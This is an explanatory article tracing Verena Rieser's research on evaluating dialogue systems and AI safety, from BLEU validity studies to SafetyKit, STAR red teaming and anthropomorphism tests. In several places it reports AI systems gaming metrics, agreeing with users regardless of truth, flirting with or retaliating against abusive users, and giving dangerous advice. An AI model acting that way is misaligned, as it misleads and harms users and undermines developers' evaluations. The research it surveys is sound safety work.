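# Verena Rieser's move from dialogue research to AI safety evaluation at Google DeepMind

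## Rieser's career and her reasons for the move

Verena Rieser is a German computer scientist who works on machines that hold conversations with people. She spent most of her career at universities in Edinburgh, where she built such machines and developed ways to judge their quality. In April 2023 she joined Google DeepMind, where she founded a team that tries to bring the viewpoints of many different people into large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

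Her research questions also changed, from whether a system's answers were good to whether they were harmful. This change came about four years before the new job, so the job doesn't explain it.

### From literature to talking machines

Rieser came to computer science through linguistics. According to *Verena Rieser*, a 2019 profile by the British innovation foundation Nesta, she had "had enough of" science by the end of her schooling in Germany and chose literature and linguistics, with journalism as a possible career. She did not yet know that AI or computational linguistics existed. A woman who taught linguistics and logic pushed her to combine her interest in language with mathematics. Rieser then took a statistics exam and went to a summer school in computational linguistics, where she met a second mentor. In an interview for Data-Driven Innovation's *Professor Verena Rieser*, she said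 she took a linguistics module on the side, liked it better than literature, and ended up in computer science.

Rieser's 2003 master's thesis at the University of Regensburg was about a washing machine that people could talk to. According to her *Media* page, the machine was called Hermine and caused a stir at that year's CeBIT, the German computer trade fair. Hermine was a dialogue system, which is software that converses with people. Some dialogue systems help users complete a task, such as washing shirts or booking a table, while open-domain systems chat about any subject.

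A spoken system of that period usually worked in stages. A speech recogniser turned sound into words, and another component worked out what the user wanted. A dialogue manager then chose what to do next, such as asking a question or starting the wash, and a final stage put that choice into words. This final stage is natural language generation (NLG), which produces text automatically from input such as a table of facts. Given a restaurant's name, price range and district, an NLG program writes a sentence recommending it. Rieser built a restaurant recommender of this sort in 2009 with Alex Gruenstein, a visiting researcher.

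By then she had taken a master's in computer science in Edinburgh and a doctorate at Saarland University (2008), and had returned to Edinburgh as a postdoctoral researcher. Much of her work in these years concerned how a dialogue manager should respond when it can never be sure the system has heard the user correctly. CamInfo, a tourist information system that she and her colleagues built by 2010, assigned probabilities to what the user might want and revised them with each new result from the speech recogniser. If "bar" and "spa" both remain likely, such a system should ask the user which one they meant.

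A designer can write a rule for when a dialogue system should ask the user a question. Rieser's 2011 book with Oliver Lemon, *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Dialogue Systems*, describes a system that learns this instead. It tries many choices, receives a numerical reward when a conversation goes well, and gradually settles on the strategy that brings the highest reward. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good conversation and express that as a number, a problem that recurs in nearly all her later work.

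Rieser also spent a year and a half in the geosciences, working on simulations of how land use might change around European cities. She mentions this in *Verena Rieser*, a Heriot-Watt University case study from about 2016, where she also describes the difficulty of finding a permanent post in the same city as her partner, an academic in the same field. She had turned down several attractive offers before she started at Heriot-Watt, in Edinburgh, in November 2011.

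She stayed at Heriot-Watt for more than eleven years. In 2013 she took a sabbatical in Silicon Valley at Nuance Communications, a speech technology company, so she had industry experience before she joined Google. Heriot-Watt made her an associate professor in 2015 and a full professor in July 2017. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics announced the 2017 promotion in *Verena Rieser Promoted to Professor*. She directed the university's natural language processing lab and was Director for Ethics at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. She also co-founded Alana AI, a conversational AI company that Heriot-Watt spun out in May 2020.

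### Losing control of the reply

In a May 2021 lecture, *A Short History of Data-driven Dialogue Systems in 5 Acts*, Rieser described two decades of changes in dialogue technology, using systems and projects she had worked on. She started with rule-based systems that companies built to meet their customers' requirements. Researchers then began to study collections of recorded conversations, and later to optimise dialogue strategies with reinforcement learning. She ended with end-to-end neural models.

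An end-to-end neural model is a single network that developers train to map input directly to a reply, without hand-written rules. They don't have to build separate stages, and the replies can sound far more natural than Hermine's. But developers can't fix a reply they dislike by finding and rewriting the line responsible, as they could with Hermine, because no such line exists.

In her lecture, Rieser argued that neural models lack control over what they generate, and that they neither adapt in real time nor take the initiative in a conversation. She also said they were not "customer-driven", unlike the rule-based systems she described at the start. These are engineering complaints, and the abstract does not mention harm. But the lack of control is almost by definition a safety problem, because a developer who cannot predict which sentences a system will produce cannot rule out dangerous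 ones.

It also changes how anyone can check the system. The designer of a rule-based assistant could read every reply it would ever give. A neural model has no finished list of replies, so developers sample its output and ask people, called raters, to judge it. A rater might mark a reply as safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two replies. Developers use these judgements, known as human feedback, to evaluate the model and to train it. Training adjusts the network to produce more of what raters approved, so the choice of raters has a considerable effect on how the system behaves.

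### What she said about harm before 2023

In the 2016 case study, Rieser described two problems at the heart of her research: understanding spoken language, which is "messier" than writing because people hesitate and repeat themselves, and deciding what a machine should say next and how. The case study contains nothing about harm. Rieser (2021) also kept a news page from her arrival at Heriot-Watt. Its headings from 2011 to the end of 2018 announce grants, keynotes, maternity leave and competition results, and none mentions safety, abuse or ethics. Short headings are weak evidence, though, and she may well have been thinking about these topics already.

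The March 2019 Nesta profile describes Rieser's concern about how chatbots respond to abuse. Her team had been a finalist in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest in which members of the public talked to university-built chatbots, and had noticed how much of what people typed or said was sexual abuse. It bothered her that many commercial systems responded by flirting or saying nothing. She blamed a culture insensitive to gender issues and put little of the problem down to faulty code, since people had written those replies and thought them good. She said bot personalities were "designed without thinking about wider societal implications", which the profile connects to a lack of interdisciplinary input.

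That diagnosis fits systems with scripted replies, where a more thoughtful engineer might have written a better line, but it applies poorly to end-to-end models, because no engineer chose their replies. By the following year she was talking about end-to-end models too.

In October 2020 she gave an interview to *MIT Technology Review* on the safety of conversational AI, around the time of the first Workshop on Safety for Conversational AI, which she had helped to organise. Companies had recently presented several very fluent language models, including Google's Meena, Facebook's Blender and OpenAI's GPT-3. Rieser expected businesses to want to use such models with customers because they were so fluent. She again worried about control, because the models learn to imitate human language and are hard to keep on one topic and away from another. They also hallucinate, meaning they state things that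 are untrue or unsupported by their source material. She knew this from her own work on task-based chatbots, which help users with specific queries. Such errors do little harm when a chatbot describes a restaurant, but could injure someone when it gives medical advice.

Rieser criticised designers who had made a bad choice in her 2019 Nesta remarks, and a technology that left designers with much less choice in her 2020 remarks in *MIT Technology Review*. Both objections concern what happens once ordinary people use a system, and making the system fluent does not resolve either.

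Rieser's funding is better evidence of her concerns than interviews are, because a researcher can voice a concern without working on it. In March 2020 she announced money for three projects: reducing abuse in conversations with digital assistants, conversational AI and gender stereotypes, and safe and secure neural learning for conversational AI. In 2021 she organised a special session on safety at SIGdial, the main annual meeting for dialogue research. The biography for her lecture that May listed "Ethics for open-domain conversational systems" first among her current interests. In 2022 she began leading Equally Safe Online, a publicly funded project that was to run until 2025.

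By the time she changed employer, safety had been a funded part of her research for three years. Her last well-documented appearance as a Heriot-Watt academic was *SafetyKit* (Rieser, 2023), a seminar for the University of Cambridge on 26 January 2023, where she presented joint work on measuring the safety of end-to-end conversational systems. She and her co-authors had assembled existing tools into a kit for quick checks, and reported that the tools could estimate how safe one system was relative to another but still had several shortcomings.

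### The move to Google DeepMind

Rieser writes in *About me* that she joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in April 2023. The Cambridge listing, which gives her affiliation as Heriot-Watt, predates the move. Affiliations on papers are a less precise guide to the date because months can pass between writing a paper and publishing it, so a paper from 2023 may describe work she did before or after the move.

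She kept her ties with the university. Some later profiles, including Scottish AI's *Verena Rieser*, still call her a professor at Heriot-Watt, which is true but slightly misleading. She gave up her full professorship and now holds an honorary one, according to a 2025 biography published by Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation. In July 2025 she returned to campus to give a talk.

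ACL's *Keynotes* (2025), the speaker list for the main conference in computational linguistics, gives her title at Google DeepMind as Senior Staff Research Scientist. She founded a team there called VOICES, short for "Voices-of-all in alignment". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people want, and the team's name suggests the difficulty that people want different things. VOICES is part of the company's generative AI unit. The team's stated mission is to make models safer and more usable for diverse communities.

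No first-person account of Rieser's reasons for the move has come to light, and her own page gives only the date. Two older remarks about her career are too general to explain the move, and she made both years earlier, about other decisions. Stemettes (2020), a British charity that encourages girls into science and technology, quoted her as saying that the defining moments of her career had "involved changing path and subject", and in the 2016 case study she said that she enjoyed learning about new things and exploring her options.

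Her later talks explain her research agenda but not her change of employer. In *Whose Gold*, the talk she gave on her return to Heriot-Watt, Rieser (2025) argued that alignment has to cover more than content safety now that AI systems are becoming social companions. She had discussed a related topic while still working at the university, on a 2022 BBC Radio 4 panel about whether chatbots could solve the problem of loneliness.

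The job clearly changed her position relative to the systems she was worried about. At Heriot-Watt, her group could build its own chatbots and examine other people's from outside. The assistants that gave flirtatious replies to abusive users in 2019 belonged to companies, so Rieser could publish findings about those replies but could not change them. The ACL biography describes her team at Google DeepMind as "a core contributor to Gemini", Google's main family of AI models. Speaker biographies tend to be generous, and this one does not say which parts of Gemini the team has altered, or how much. It does place her inside the organisation that trains the model and decides what to measure before releasing it.

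## Measuring quality and safety at Heriot-Watt

Rieser's group studied how to score language systems before she turned to safety. In 2017, she and her colleagues found that most researchers relied on scores that only weakly reflected what people thought of the systems' sentences. The safety tests she helped assemble a few years later had a similar weakness.

### Automatic metrics and human ratings

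An automatic metric is a formula or program that scores a system's output without asking a person. Many NLG metrics compare the output with a reference, a sentence that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that the two share. Such metrics are fast and cheap. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, cite a survey finding that up to 60% of NLG research from 2012 to 2015 relied on automatic metrics.

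A metric is valid to the degree that it measures what researchers want it to measure. BLEU measures a sentence's overlap with a reference, but researchers want to know whether the sentence is good. BLEU is valid for that purpose only if good sentences tend to overlap with the reference more than bad ones do.

To test this, Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek, Amanda Cercas Curry and Rieser collected 2,460 outputs from three data-driven systems (RNNLG, TGEN and LOLS) across three datasets about hotels and restaurants. They scored the outputs with 21 metrics. About half compared words or meanings, while the rest measured properties such as sentence length, readability and grammar. Three crowdworkers also rated each output from 1 to 6 on informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the input), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality.

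The team then calculated Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The strongest correlation for any metric was 0.33, between the number of words in a sentence and its informativeness, for one system on one dataset. This correlation was much weaker elsewhere. BLEU's best result was 0.30, and random scores reached 0.09. When the team compared two outputs for the same input, the metrics ordered them as the raters did 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

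The metrics did better at the level of whole systems, and they also gave low scores to terrible sentences, such as one system's "i but i but i but i", which raters marked down too. The word-based metrics reached correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 for outputs that raters found uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good ones. Raters considered 79% of the outputs informative, so the task was mostly to distinguish between decent sentences, which the metrics could not do. A developer could reasonably use them to find a broken system, but not to choose between two working ones.

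The raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so no metric could have matched them exactly. But this does not explain the gap between raters and metrics in cases like the Donatello hotel. Given the hotel's name and its internet access, LOLS produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Raters gave this the top mark of 6. The word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, scored it below 1.5 because they compared it with the reference "the donatello has internet".

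Novikova and colleagues blamed the failings of word-based metrics on two assumptions, that the reference answers are correct and that they cover every acceptable answer. But crowdworkers had written the references, and one read "Fifth Floor does not allow childs". A system that copied the mistake would gain points for it. The LOLS system had been trained to optimise BLEU and a similar metric, so it could learn the metrics' flaws.

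### A false sentence with a high score

Rieser, Novikova and Dušek also ran the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for systems that turn restaurant data into sentences. Crowdworkers supplied about 50,000 examples. For a fifth of these, the organisers showed the workers pictures instead of text, because people who saw pictures wrote more natural and varied sentences. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compared 62 systems from 17 institutions.

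In her 2020 keynote at WiNLP, a workshop on widening participation in language research, Rieser used an example from the challenge. The input is a name (Cotto), a venue type (coffee shop) and a location (near The Bakers). The scoring below is an illustration, not a competition result.

Suppose the only reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers", and the score is the share of words in the output that also appear in the reference:

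- "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" scores 6/7, because only "pub" fails to match.
- "Cotto is near The Bakers" scores 5/5.

The pub sentence is false and still scores 86%. The other sentence gets full marks although it leaves out what Cotto is.

BLEU partly corrects for this with a penalty for short outputs. If the reference has *r* words and the output has a smaller number *c*, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). With single-word matching, the incomplete sentence drops from full marks to 0.45 and the pub sentence drops to 0.64, so the false pub sentence now scores higher than the true but incomplete one.

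Dušek and colleagues found that the neural systems in the competition generally scored well on word overlap and that people found their sentences natural. One of them, SLUG, won. But plain neural models without a strong mechanism for controlling content often failed to express the input correctly, and hand-engineered systems could beat them on overall quality. Errors of this kind prompted Rieser's 2020 warning about medical advice.

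### Language models as judges

Metrics have improved since 2017. Developers can now use a large language model to judge an output, and such a model can distinguish a pub from a coffee shop. The 2017 correlations are therefore a poor guide to how well today's automatic judges work. Researchers still have to check those judges against people, though, and the results depend on what they instruct the judges to look for.

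*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three language models as judges to label 2,240 replies from eight AI models to frustrated or abusive users. Two people independently labelled 872 of the replies. The researchers compared the judges' labels with the human ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge raises false alarms or misses cases. The judges scored 0.836 for "hard disengagement", where the assistant refuses to continue and offers no way to resume, and 0.644 to 0.675 for "soft withdrawal", which includes pausing while inviting the user to come back.

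The three judges agreed with each other on at least 95% of their labels for withdrawal of any kind. Guey and colleagues rightly don't treat this as evidence that the labels are valid, since judges can make the same mistake and raw agreement looks high whenever one label is much more common. People also agreed less about soft withdrawal than about hard disengagement. So a better judge helps a lot when the concept is clear, but it can't determine what a vague concept means.

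### Abuse in the Alexa Prize conversations

Rieser's research on safety grew out of the abuse that users directed at her team's Alexa Prize bot. The New Statesman reported in 2021 that the severity and type of abuse were unexpected. In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser studied how conversational systems responded to sexual harassment.

In the revised version, Cercas Curry and Rieser's *#MeToo*, they estimated that 4% of 360,000 conversations included sexually explicit messages from the user. This is a rough figure because it comes from a keyword search. They condensed a sample of the messages into 35 prompts of four types:

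- questions about gender and sexuality, such as asking the system its gender
- sexualised comments, such as "I love watching porn"
- sexualised insults
- sexual requests and demands

They gave these prompts to four commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Cortana), four rule-based chatbots and four data-driven systems. For comparison, they added chatbots designed for sexual conversation. Two annotators then sorted the 689 replies into categories such as polite refusal, joke, flirtation and retaliation.

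The commercial assistants mostly avoided the subject by saying they didn't understand, offering search results or giving no answer, though they often played along with questions about gender. Rule-based chatbots gave more varied replies and often deflected. Data-driven systems were mostly incoherent, but they sometimes sounded flirtatious or insulted the user in return.

The team had trained one of the data-driven systems themselves, using 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages with the profanity filtered out, to see whether clean data would produce clean behaviour. When asked a sexual question about its body, the model still replied "How about you ask me?". Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that biased data was not the cause, and that the problem had more to do with how people construct meaning in context. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a profanity filter would leave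 in plenty of flirting that contains no rude words. It does show that removing offensive words is not enough to prevent such replies.

They also criticised the usual practice of evaluating these systems by customer satisfaction, warning that systems might learn to agree with users "regardless of what is factually or morally right". As with BLEU, a system could score well on satisfaction while doing something its designers should not want. They argued that evaluation should include how a system handles socially sensitive situations.

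In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) examined which replies to abuse were appropriate. They drew 109 prompts from 600,000 conversations, about 5% of which contained abuse, and collected 2,441 system replies. They then asked 472 crowdworkers to rate whether the replies would be acceptable at work.

Raters scored polite refusal highest, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer came next at 0.45, and flirting and retaliation came last at about 0.34 each. These gaps are small compared with the spread of individual ratings. Raters aged 45 and over put jokes last, but those aged 25 to 34 put them second. In response to sexual demands, avoiding a direct answer scored slightly higher than polite refusal. The researchers found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings, but this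 analysis included only 60 women.

To remove spammers, the researchers excluded anyone who usually rated the sexual chatbots' replies highly. This was sensible quality control, but it also removed people who sincerely found such replies acceptable, which partly explains why flirting ranked low.

The crowdworkers also rated the replies as bystanders, so their ratings show which replies people find appropriate but not which ones stop the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser said the next step was to test replies on real users. Another team later measured whether users repeated the abuse and found that avoidance was the most successful strategy.

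In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) gathered real abuse towards three conversational systems and had several expert annotators label it. The resulting dataset contained more sexual aggression than other commonly used datasets of abusive language, and existing abuse detectors scored below 0.90 F1 on it.

These findings are about older systems. In tests by Guey and colleagues from July 2026, the user asked for help with a harmless task and became steadily more insulting. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in 24 of 48 conversations. Claude Fable 5 never did so, but it stepped back while remaining available in 42. Grok 4.5 carried on with some task-related work in 44. The tests used general verbal abuse and had no category for flirting, so they don't directly update the 2018 results, but they do show that developers still haven't converged on one way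 to respond to abuse.

### Three ways a chatbot can be unsafe

By 2021 Rieser was working on safety with researchers from Facebook and elsewhere. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) described three kinds of harmful behaviour.

In the **Instigator effect**, the system produces harmful content itself. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hateful messages in 2016 before the company shut it down. In a milder case, the Heriot-Watt team's own bot, Alana, read out a news article and announced that "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is harmless to an adult but not to a small child.

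The **Yea-Sayer effect** occurs when a system agrees with harmful content or otherwise responds badly to it. When a tester told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women :(". A reply such as "I agree with you!" is safe on its own, so a test has to account for the preceding message.

The **Impostor effect** occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a critical situation. In one study, a participant told Siri he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. He concluded that he could drink until ten, a mistake the researchers judged potentially fatal.

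Rieser and six co-authors, led by Emily Dinan of Facebook AI Research, refined this work in SafetyKit, the 2022 paper behind Rieser's Cambridge seminar. They widened the Impostor effect to cover any false impression of a system's nature or abilities, including that it is human. People tend to trust a chatbot more when it seems human, which makes its bad advice more dangerous.

To test for the Instigator effect, SafetyKit sends a chatbot messages that range from innocuous to deliberately provocative. Three existing tools then check its replies: a list of offensive words, a classifier trained on unsafe dialogue, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The researchers checked the tools on 500 messages that people had already labelled. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's flagged messages that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flagged.

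| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 94% | 7% |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 70% | 49% |
| Perspective API | 82% | 35% |

Even the most sensitive tool missed half of the unsafe messages. Dinan and colleagues report that it also raised some odd alarms, such as flagging a chatbot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine.

The errors make the results hard to interpret. At least one tool flagged 44% of replies by DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot model, to ordinary unsafe messages, but only 19% of its replies to messages from people trying to provoke it. DialoGPT was probably not safer when provoked. The researchers suggest that the provocations were subtler, so either the chatbot failed to understand them or the tools missed the offence in its replies.

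The Yea-Sayer test had a more basic problem with detecting agreement. It gave each chatbot 510 insulting generalisations about social groups and used four tools to estimate whether the reply agreed. One tool treated negations such as "don't" as signs of disagreement. But more than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase picked up from its Reddit training data, and went on to agree with the insult. Negation detection had a correlation of −0.09 with human labels for 75 replies, no better than chance. A classifier that took the conversation into account did best, at 0.61.

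Three of the researchers had produced those labels, and their labels were fairly consistent. But all three thought it was a mistake to measure whether a chatbot agreed with a remark, and the labels made a poor safety test for that reason. A chatbot that answers a racist remark with "I'm not sure what you mean by that" has not agreed with it, but it has not responded appropriately either.

SafetyKit had no tool to test for the Impostor effect, the effect most likely to cause physical injury. Rieser and her co-authors knew of few open-source tools and thought the right response depended too much on the situation. They recommended that developers detect requests for critical advice and answer them with text from experts.

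Rieser and her co-authors built the kit for English, mostly with data from crowdworkers in the United States, and warned that majority labels could erase minority views. They decided against combining the results into one overall score because developers might optimise for it. They also wrote that a good result was not enough to justify releasing a model.

### Deciding whether to release a model

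If no test can show that a chatbot is safe, its developers need another way to decide whether to release it. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a framework for this decision in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (2022). The same seven people wrote SafetyKit, and they had published an earlier version of the framework in 2021.

They defined safety as resilience, meaning the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. They rejected the definition "the absence of risk" because nobody can check every possible reply, ideas of acceptable language differ between cultures and change over time, and some consequences may take years to appear. Under their definition, a chatbot that passes every test on release day can still be unsafe if nobody notices when circumstances change. The 2021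 version gives the example of a bot that tells people to go out and meet their friends, which is usually good advice, but following it would have broken the law in many countries during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The framework has eight elements. Researchers state the model's intended use and audience, imagine its possible benefits and harms, and then test for them. They seek views from outside the team, set policies for access, tell users about the model's limits, and give people a way to report problems that leads to changes in the model.

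Bergman and colleagues apply these elements to two imaginary releases of the same chatbot. In one, researchers publish the model for others to build on. They can ask people to apply for access or release different versions in stages, but they have little control over what happens afterwards. In the other, they put a small demonstration on a website, where they can limit the number of users, set a minimum age and withdraw access if a new danger appears. Testing the model alone would not reveal these differences, because the model is the same in both releases.

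The framework has no threshold for acceptable risk, so two teams could work through all eight elements for the same chatbot and reach opposite decisions. Bergman and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a companion chatbot that comforts millions of lonely people but harms a handful. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms might release it, while someone who puts individual rights first might not.

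## Measuring harm in use at Google DeepMind

At Heriot-Watt, Rieser and her colleagues mostly tested chatbots by examining their replies. In October 2023, six months after she joined Google DeepMind, she and twelve colleagues there published a plan for testing what happens when people read a reply, believe it and act on it.

### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) takes its main idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a system separately and judge the whole system by the combined results. This suited industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it suits software badly because people use software in ways its designers never planned, and harm can arise even when every part works.

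Weidinger and colleagues thought AI developers were repeating this mistake by testing little besides the model. They proposed sociotechnical evaluation, which has three layers:

- Capability tests examine the model's output and components such as its training data and filters.
- Human interaction tests examine what happens to the people who use the system.
- Systemic impact tests examine the effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

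Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time. Each layer adds context that the model's output alone does not provide. The team illustrates this with an extended example about false information. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. A capability test could have shown that an image generator could produce such a picture, but it would probably not have shown that newsrooms would believe it.

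At the capability layer, evaluators can compare a model's statements with a source such as Wikipedia, or ask people whether the cited references support them. But accuracy is a poor guide to harm, because a small, believable error may mislead many people, while a fake video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody. Weidinger and colleagues wanted evaluators to also consider how credible a falsehood is and how much it would matter, for instance just before an election. They admitted that this is hard to quantify.

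At the human interaction layer, researchers run experiments to test whether people can recognise false content and whether it changes their beliefs. Earlier studies suggest that labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones. Testing the model alone would not reveal this effect, because it depends on what readers infer from a missing label.

At the systemic layer, researchers might track public trust in the media or the amount of synthetic content in circulation. Trust in the media can fall for many reasons, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI. One research team got around a similar problem by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to an AI system.

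Such evidence arrives only after release, too late to influence the original design. Forecasts and small pilot releases can help, but a forecast depends on its assumptions, and a pilot may not predict what happens when millions of people use the system. The layer closest to societal harm is therefore the least useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The framework also doesn't solve the validity problem Rieser had met with BLEU. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of tests for harmful stereotypes. Some of those tests counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", which isn't obviously a harmful stereotype.

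### What developers were not testing

The team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of, up to 10 October 2023. They found three gaps. Several risks had few or no tests, most tests were at the capability layer, and 75% of all the tests examined text. Only four covered audio and none covered video, although systems could already generate convincing speech and music.

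Even the better-studied risks had thin coverage. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out, and 60 of these covered only text. About one in six measured whether a model associated certain jobs with men or women. Few of the evaluations covered age, disability, religion or social class.

When Google DeepMind (2023) announced the framework, it called for adapting existing evaluation methods to generative AI. This is quick, but it can also spread a test's limitations. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Winogender and Winobias, which test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers made these narrow tests the standard way to measure social bias in general, then copied their focus on gender and jobs when they tested image generators.

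Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same three gaps. They counted 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% of which measured associations between gender and jobs. They still found four evaluations for audio and none for video. But this only weakly confirms the first review, because its thirteen authors, including Rieser, all worked on the second, and the second search ended only two months after the first. Both reviews describe testing as it stood in late 2023.

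A more recent and more independent review suggests that some gaps have persisted. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources. Only 8% of the release reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. The study covers properties of models that evaluators can assess without a particular application in mind, so it provides little evidence on whether developers now do more testing with users.

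### Directing the red team

Red teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the weakness. When red teamers choose their own targets, they tend to return to weaknesses they know or can exploit easily, so hiring more people may produce more of the same attacks. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to spread the effort more evenly by giving each red teamer specific instructions. Rieser was one of the paper's twelve authors.

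A program writes the red teamers' instructions by filling in a template at random. The instructions specify which rule of a safety policy to test, what kind of use to imitate and how adversarial to be. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specify a social group, defined by gender, race or both. Red teamers pick their own topic. Since the researchers know what each person was told to do, they can work out which combinations led to failures.

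In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model. The researchers had medical professionals judge medical conversations, fact-checkers judge those about public affairs, and members of a targeted group judge conversations about that group. They reasoned that group members know the insults aimed at them and have the strongest claim to decide what is offensive.

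Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their judgements in writing. If their ratings were at least two points apart, for example if one said the model had definitely broken the rule and the other said it probably had not, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings, so the disagreement remained in the data.

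Some disputes were about the rules themselves, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counts as promoting them. Overall agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Weidinger and colleagues considered this reasonable for the subject and comparable to the agreement in earlier red teaming.

They also collected ratings from people outside the targeted groups to find out whether matching mattered. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. The difference for stereotypes was much smaller (44% and 41%) and could easily have been due to chance.

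Raters who were members of the groups more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged a model for failing to challenge a user's offensive remark. Members' higher rate of objections doesn't prove that they were more accurate. The case for giving them priority rests partly on the moral claim that the people affected should have more say. Matching attackers to the groups did not significantly change how often their attacks succeeded.

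Using random combinations, the researchers found that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about some groups of non-White women. Simpler tests would have missed this because the likelihood did not differ by race or gender alone.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared a sample of their conversations with samples from two earlier red-teaming efforts and with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. The STAR conversations concentrated on race, gender and medicine, as intended. But about 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with just over 1% of the STAR sample. Good instructions can spread testers across the harms that developers have listed, but the list may still be incomplete.

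### Machines that sound human

Some replies can mislead people simply because they sound human, even if they break no rule on hate speech or medical advice. Rieser studied this problem at Heriot-Watt as part of her work on the Impostor effect, and she continued after the move. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) lists her under her old university, with a note about her new employer.

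They define anthropomorphism as attributing human characteristics or behaviour to things that are not human. In their account, a dialogue system seems human because of many cues together rather than any single feature, much as lines and patches of paint together form a face in a portrait. These cues include a voice, hesitations such as "um", expressions of sympathy and the word "I".

A reply meant to remove the illusion can still contain cues. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the system loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The system answers that it has no body or emotions, but it says "I" throughout. Abercrombie and colleagues offer a version that refers to "language models" instead.

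They warn that a humanlike style can encourage unjustified trust, especially among children and lonely people, and that female voices in subservient roles can reinforce stereotypes about women. Removing every humanlike cue is not a simple remedy, because a phrase such as "I'm not sure but..." makes a system sound more human but may also make users less likely to overestimate its knowledge. They recommend judging each cue in context; shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, does little harm. They also noted that researchers had no method for quantifying the cues and relating them to harms.

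Rieser and nine co-authors supplied part of this method two years later in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut et al., 2025). They measured 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have feelings or other internal states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. They tested four models from 2024, all since superseded: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

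The researchers wrote 120 opening messages and adapted each to eight situations, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This gave 960 openings. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and continued each conversation until the tested model had replied five times, which produced 4,800 replies per model. Three language models then checked each reply for each behaviour, which counted as present if at least two of them detected it. For the use of "I" and similar pronouns, a program counted the words instead.

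All four models behaved similarly. Their behaviour was mostly relationship-building, and each used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings in more than half its replies. Such behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the first reply at least half the time, so a single-question test would have missed those cases.

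In the 2023 framework, Weidinger and colleagues had written that tests of human interaction always need human participants, and that simulated users were not yet developed enough to support responsible decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues used simulated users anyway, but checked the results against people. They recruited 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many humanlike behaviours and the other to show few.

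On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. People who had used the first version were also more likely to describe it in language that suited a person. The behaviours that the automated test counts therefore affect how people see a chatbot, so the test has much better support than BLEU had when most researchers were using it.

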